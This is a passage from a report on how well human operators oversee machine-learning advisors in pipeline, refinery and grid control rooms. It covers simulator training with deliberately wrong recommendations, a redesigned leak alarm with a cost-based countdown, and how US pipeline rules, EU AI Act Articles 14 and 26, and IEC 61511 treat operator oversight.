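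A click to acknowledge the advice doesn't do the same job. The formaldehyde simulator required one, and participants frequently forgot it.

### Practising with a model that fails

The life-support experiment supports deliberate failures more directly. Of the 44 people who had seen the aid fail once, 2 followed a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. If the early failure made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the finding is promising but would benefit from replication.

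Operators in the Sasol trial abandoned a better strategy partly because nobody told them how well they had done. This suggests that a trainer who slips a wrong recommendation into a simulator session should show the operator afterwards which reading contradicted it. The session should also include the alarms that operators get at work, which Enbridge's simulator left out.

If too many of the recommendations in training are wrong, say half, operators may learn to reject the model's good advice too. Trainers would also need to count how often operators reject correct recommendations and check that this number doesn't rise.

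### Which designs have the best evidence

| Design | Tested with | Main result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays of trends and physical constraints | Working operators on plant simulators | Faster responses; earlier detection or better diagnosis in some versions | Good |
| Flood display with training in how to use it | 24 certified operators | More events answered, fewer false responses | Fair |
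| State-based alarms | 11 working operators | Lower workload, similar flaring | Fair for workload, poor for safety |
| Practice with a wrong diagnosis | 88 students | 95% rejected a later error, against 80% | Fair, but no plant operators |
| Alarm priorities | Mostly students | Faster responses | Fair for novices, weaker for professionals |
| Sensor attributions | Recorded data | Often name the wrong instrument | Poor |
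| Graded alarms; asking the operator first | Not part of these trials | – | Mainly argument |

"Good" is relative, since even the top-ranked displays were tested with small groups in simulators. They rank first because professional operators used them and because the improvements were not limited to workload. Practice with failures would rank higher on relevance alone, because it is the only design in the table for which researchers measured whether people rejected an aid's wrong diagnosis.

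The alarm and display designs with the best evidence are the least specific to machine learning. A plant that plans to install a neural network could start by improving its trend displays, which would help operators catch the network's mistakes and other problems.

### A redesigned leak alarm

The leak alarm at San Pedro Bay gave controllers a location that was wrong and a percentage that was hard to interpret. A better one could show the evidence and say what will happen next. The readings below are invented, for a line much like that one:

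| Element | On the screen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw imbalance | 400 barrels in, 380 out, 2 more held in the line and tank: 18 missing in the past hour, with a trend across restarts | Partly tested, in displays of physical constraints |
| Data quality | Meters agree with their check meters; radio link up all hour; water content 50%, outside the tested range | Untested |
| Past false alarms | 52 on this line in the past year, of which 3 had this much oil missing with good meters | Untested |
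| Time left | 5 minutes, counting down | Untested |
| Default action | Pumps stop, then valves close in the prescribed order | Untested in this form |

The trend is there because each restart at San Pedro Bay looked like a new false alarm. If the screen added up the missing oil across all eight, the total would keep growing, and random meter errors shouldn't produce that pattern. The alarm should also stay on the screen after the pumps stop, until someone has found the cause. At Marshall, the leak alarm cleared when the flow stopped, and the next shift never heard about it.

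A display that counts past false alarms also needs to show how many resembled the present one. "52 false alarms and no leaks" is true, but it would encourage a controller to dismiss the present alarm, even though only three of the 52 looked like it. Staff at Marshall went wrong by relying on a rate for the whole network.

Engineers can work out roughly how long a controller should have. Oil is disappearing at 18 barrels an hour, or 0.3 a minute. The San Pedro Bay spill cost about $160 million for 588 barrels, or $272,000 a barrel. If the chance of a real leak is 1 in 15, as for the confirmed alarms above, each minute of waiting costs on average

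0.3 × $272,000 ÷ 15 ≈ $5,400

while a stop wastes $50,000 in the 14 cases out of 15 without a leak, or about $47,000 on average. After about nine minutes, waiting has cost more than stopping would have. A five-minute limit leaves time to look at the meters but not to spend two hours comparing them. The cost per barrel is only an average, and the first barrels of a spill may cost more than the later ones, which would argue for an even shorter limit.

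When the time runs out, the default action takes effect even if no one has decided that the leak is real. A controller could stop the countdown only by naming evidence against a leak, such as a failed meter that accounts for the missing oil. Controllers could still get used to typing "meter fault", just as Enbridge's staff got used to exceeding their ten-minute rule. The company would therefore have to compare every cancelled countdown with what happened to the line.

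Some of the untested elements could make things worse. At San Pedro Bay, the data-quality line would have ruled out the radio link as an excuse, but it would also have shown the controllers that the water content was outside the tested range. They were already blaming the water, and an official-looking warning might have convinced them they were right.

A simulator trial could test this by comparing the new screen with the old one on a mixture of real leaks and false alarms. It would need to be larger than the trials of the displays above. If controllers stopped the line for 60% of real leaks with the old screen and 80% with the new one, a trial in which each controller faced one leak would need about 80 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Giving each controller several leaks would reduce that number, but after the first leak they would expect another.

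## What regulations and standards require of the operator

A simulator trial of a new leak alarm takes time and might embarrass the company that runs it, so it matters whether any rule requires one. Rules can require a company to provide something, such as a trained person or a stop button, or to measure something, such as how many true alarms its staff dismiss. Inspectors can more easily check what a company provides, because a button or a training record either exists or doesn't. But a plant can have the required buttons and records and still have an operator who approves everything.

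### US pipeline control rooms

PHMSA, the American pipeline regulator, published two control room rules with nearly identical wording in December 2009 (Federal Register, 2009). One covers gas pipelines (49 CFR 192.631) and the other covers oil and other hazardous liquids (49 CFR 195.446). The liquids rule, as it stood in August 2026 (eCFR, *§ 195.446 Control room management*), applies to any company whose controllers run a pipeline through SCADA, whether the leak detector is a neural network or a fixed limit.

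Each company needs a written alarm management plan. Every month it must identify safety-related points that gave false alarms, had their alarms inhibited, or ran on manually entered values for too long. At least once a year it must verify the alarm limits, review whether the plan is effective, and monitor each controller's workload so that controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and react. It must correct any deficiencies it finds.

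The monthly list gives a company part of the data it needs to calculate an override rate. It shows which points gave false alarms, but not what the controller did about them. The rule does not require a matching list of true alarms that controllers dismissed. Those would come up mainly in the review after a reportable accident. The deficiencies that the company must look for in that review include fatigue, faulty equipment and SCADA performance, but not how controllers judged the alarms.

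A company can comply with the fatigue provisions and still have an exhausted controller at the console. Shifts must leave enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and the company must set a maximum number of working hours. The dayshift controller at San Pedro Bay had slept only about two hours. An inspector who reads a schedule can confirm that it leaves controllers time to sleep, but can't tell whether they are exhausted.

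Companies must also teach controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise, where people talk through an imagined event. Since January 2018, controllers have also had to train with the colleagues they would work with in an emergency, which at Marshall would have included the leak analyst. The control room rule sets no pass mark for this training. A separate American rule on qualifications requires companies to evaluate whether people can recognise and react to abnormal conditions, but a written exam can satisfy it.

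The Marshall spill happened in July 2010, after PHMSA had published the control room rules but before the first compliance deadline. By the time of the San Pedro Bay spill in 2021, every part of the liquids rule was in force. The San Pedro Bay spill shows that a company can operate under a detailed rule on alarms and training while its controllers have no formal training on the leak detection system. It doesn't prove that the rule is useless, because nobody can count the spills the rule prevented.

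Inspectors can ask for more than the rule specifies. Slides by the Railroad Commission of Texas (2016), which regulates the state's pipelines, include questions about which metrics show that an alarm plan is effective and whether controllers have enough time to react. But the company chooses the metrics, and it could answer with an average number of alarms per hour, which does not measure whether controllers believe the alarms.

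### Advice on AI in industrial control

The American pipeline rules were not written with machine learning in mind. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies published guidance on it in December 2025, but they state that everything in the guidance is voluntary.

When a model only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest handling those recommendations through the plant's existing change-review process. When AI actively changes the control logic, they suggest adding intervention points, where a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the state of the process triggers human intervention. On the distillation column, a learned controller might change the reflux by up to 5% on its own, while larger changes would wait for the operator. If 3% of its 144 moves per shift exceeded that limit, the operator would have about four to examine, which is manageable.

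The limit has to cover the total change as well as single moves, because twenty successive cuts of 1% reduce the reflux by 18% in less than two hours, and none of them would reach the operator.

The agencies want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch. They also recommend contracts that let the plant disable AI features. This is good advice, but manual control may be a weak fallback where operators are out of practice, as they may be at ENEOS.

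Plants should also know how a model's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. For the imaginary pipeline detector, this comparison showed that only one alarm in 275 was real. A supplier who quotes only a 95% detection rate has not made this comparison. Another useful recommendation is to log the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can see which changes came from the model. In advisory mode, though, the log would also need to link each recommendation to the operator's entry.

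The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Yet they depend on the same staff to catch its errors, and they list maintaining those skills as a benefit of having a person in the loop. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice makes that benefit doubtful in advisory mode. The agencies' suggestion that staff learn to check the AI against other sensors, or what they can see and hear themselves, is more promising because these checks give the operator independent information.

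The guidance includes a fictional business case for a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% higher equipment effectiveness. It also requires false alarms to be rare. But it has no target for how often maintenance staff should catch a wrong prediction, so the project could meet all its goals even if nobody checked the model.

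### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

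These articles cover competence and authority well, two of the five conditions for real oversight. A safe stop is at least a partial alternative to the model's setting. But neither article specifies how much time the overseer should have or requires a source of information independent of the model.

Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent this bias, so awareness is a modest goal. A warning in the manual might satisfy an inspector without changing what operators do at the console.

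### When a model counts as a safety component

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. In critical infrastructure, these are safety components used to manage and operate digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include refineries, chemical plants or oil pipelines. A model used in one of these facilities can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment, as some pressure equipment does.

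*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimization, assistance or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition therefore excludes an optimizer that can only waste steam but probably includes one that could burst a vessel.

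The supplier assesses whether a system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a plant changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the plant takes on the supplier's duties. This could happen if a plant bought an optimizer to save steam and then began relying on it to keep the pressure safe.

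The draft guidelines are narrower than the list of sectors suggests. As McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and a government must have designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The same detector could be high-risk at a large grid company and unregulated at a small one. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, draws the line as follows:

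| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | Safety component in the water supply |
| Grid anomaly detector that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Not stated |
| Grid anomaly detector whose findings an operator checks | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
| Outage warnings sent to a grid control room | No | One precaution among several |
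| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Forecasts of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |

The two grid anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart, since a detector that supports decisions presumably has an operator who checks its findings. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's classification, which makes the exemption even harder to explain. If the Commission keeps the exemption, a supplier could exempt a detector from Article 14 by stating that an operator checks its alarms. The law would then require very little regarding the operator's ability to check them.

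The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It points out that a false warning does not itself cause an outage, but false warnings can lead operators to ignore real ones, and a warning system can fail silently, as FirstEnergy's did. The exemption makes sense only if the grid company has other ways to notice the problem.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone who runs a power grid or a water network. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission has to write a separate version for machinery into the machinery regulation by the same date.

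McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs a detector in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14. Routine retraining that the supplier planned from the start probably wouldn't count as a significant change.

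The classification guidelines were still a draft in early December. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even that version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has not yet published its guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements. Technical standards are late too. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. Suppliers therefore have no official test of whether people can oversee a system "effectively".

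All companies that use AI at work, including refineries, must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Until July 2026 they had to ensure that staff knew enough, but under the amended text they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge in any individual. An inspector can ask whether a course took place, but the company has no duty to show that an operator learned anything from it.

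### Functional safety standards

Standards for safety interlocks are much stricter about measurement. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires protection to be separate enough from control that a failure in the control system does not compromise it. On the distillation column, that could mean giving the interlock its own thermocouple.

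IEC 61511 also has plants check their assumptions against experience. Engineers must compare how often an interlock has to act with the figure they used in the risk assessment, because

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the interlock fails

If an interlock has to act once in ten years and fails one time in a hundred, the plant can expect an accident once in 1,000 years. If a learned optimizer then runs the process closer to its limits, so that the interlock has to act once a year, the expected interval falls to 100 years even though the interlock is unchanged. A plant that follows the standard should notice the extra demands and learn that something upstream has become less reliable. It would not learn whether the model's settings had become worse or the operator was catching fewer bad ones.

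The standards give less guidance on AI itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the parent standard, recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at the top three of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes between AI that is part of a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI that engineers have completely separated from one. The optimizer that makes the interlock act more often would fall into the second group. As a technical report, however, TR 5469 contains no requirements. ISO and IEC were still drafting a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC also say that existing international standards on AI mostly concern office computing rather than industrial control.

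### Could an inspector tell?

A draft European rule for drug factories, on which the European Commission consulted in 2025, comes closest to requiring companies to measure how well operators perform. If a company tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to monitor that person's training and consistent performance, as it would for any other manual process (Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*).

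| Text | Status in December 2026 | What the company or supplier must provide | What it must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pipeline rules | Binding | Defined authority, time for sleep, training, alarm plan | False alarms and controllers' workload |
| 2025 guidance on AI | Advice | Intervention points, fallback, training | Model errors, including false positives |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding later | Suitable design, safe stop, competent overseer with authority | No override rate |
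| IEC 61511 | Voluntary, but regulators often treat it as good practice | Separate protection, training | Demands on interlocks and their failures |
| Draft Annex 22 | Draft | A defined role for the operator | The operator's performance, if it replaces testing of the model |

An inspector could use any of these texts to identify the worst cases of nominal oversight, such as an overseer with no training or no authority to stop the system. But two operators could both have a training certificate, a stop button and a 98% acceptance rate, even if one examines each recommendation and the other accepts them without checking. Only the draft for drug factories requires evidence that would distinguish the two.

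There are good reasons for flexible wording. A pipeline with one leak alarm and a refinery console with hundreds of alarms need different arrangements. A rule from 2009 can still cover a neural network because it doesn't specify the technology. Companies also find ways to meet a required number, such as by widening alarm limits to reduce the alarm count. Research doesn't support any particular pass mark either, since error rates varied widely even between similar life-support experiments. EU legislators gave another reason, the burden on smaller companies, when they weakened the training duty.

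Flexible wording also has drawbacks. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) takes 27 pages to explain how the regulator applies its two rules. More importantly, companies seldom publish evidence of their own operators' mistakes, so if they can choose which evidence to provide, they will probably provide training records. Plants already have to test their interlocks. If a plant also counts on an operator to reduce a risk tenfold, it seems reasonable to ask for a test of the operator's part.

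Such a test can be short. Suppose a trainer puts ten incorrect recommendations into a simulator session and an operator has to reject at least eight. An operator who catches 90% of errors would pass 93% of the time, while one who catches half would pass about 5%. The session would also need plenty of correct recommendations, and operators who expect a test would probably do better than they do on a quiet night shift.

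The case for requiring companies to measure operators' oversight is stronger than the case for requiring a minimum score. A regulator could make companies report how often operators reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones, then wait for several years of results before deciding what is acceptable. PHMSA could start by expanding the monthly list of false alarms to include true alarms and what the controller did about each alarm. Real leaks would be too rare to give a meaningful rate for any one company, so PHMSA would have to combine results from many companies or require drills with simulated leaks.
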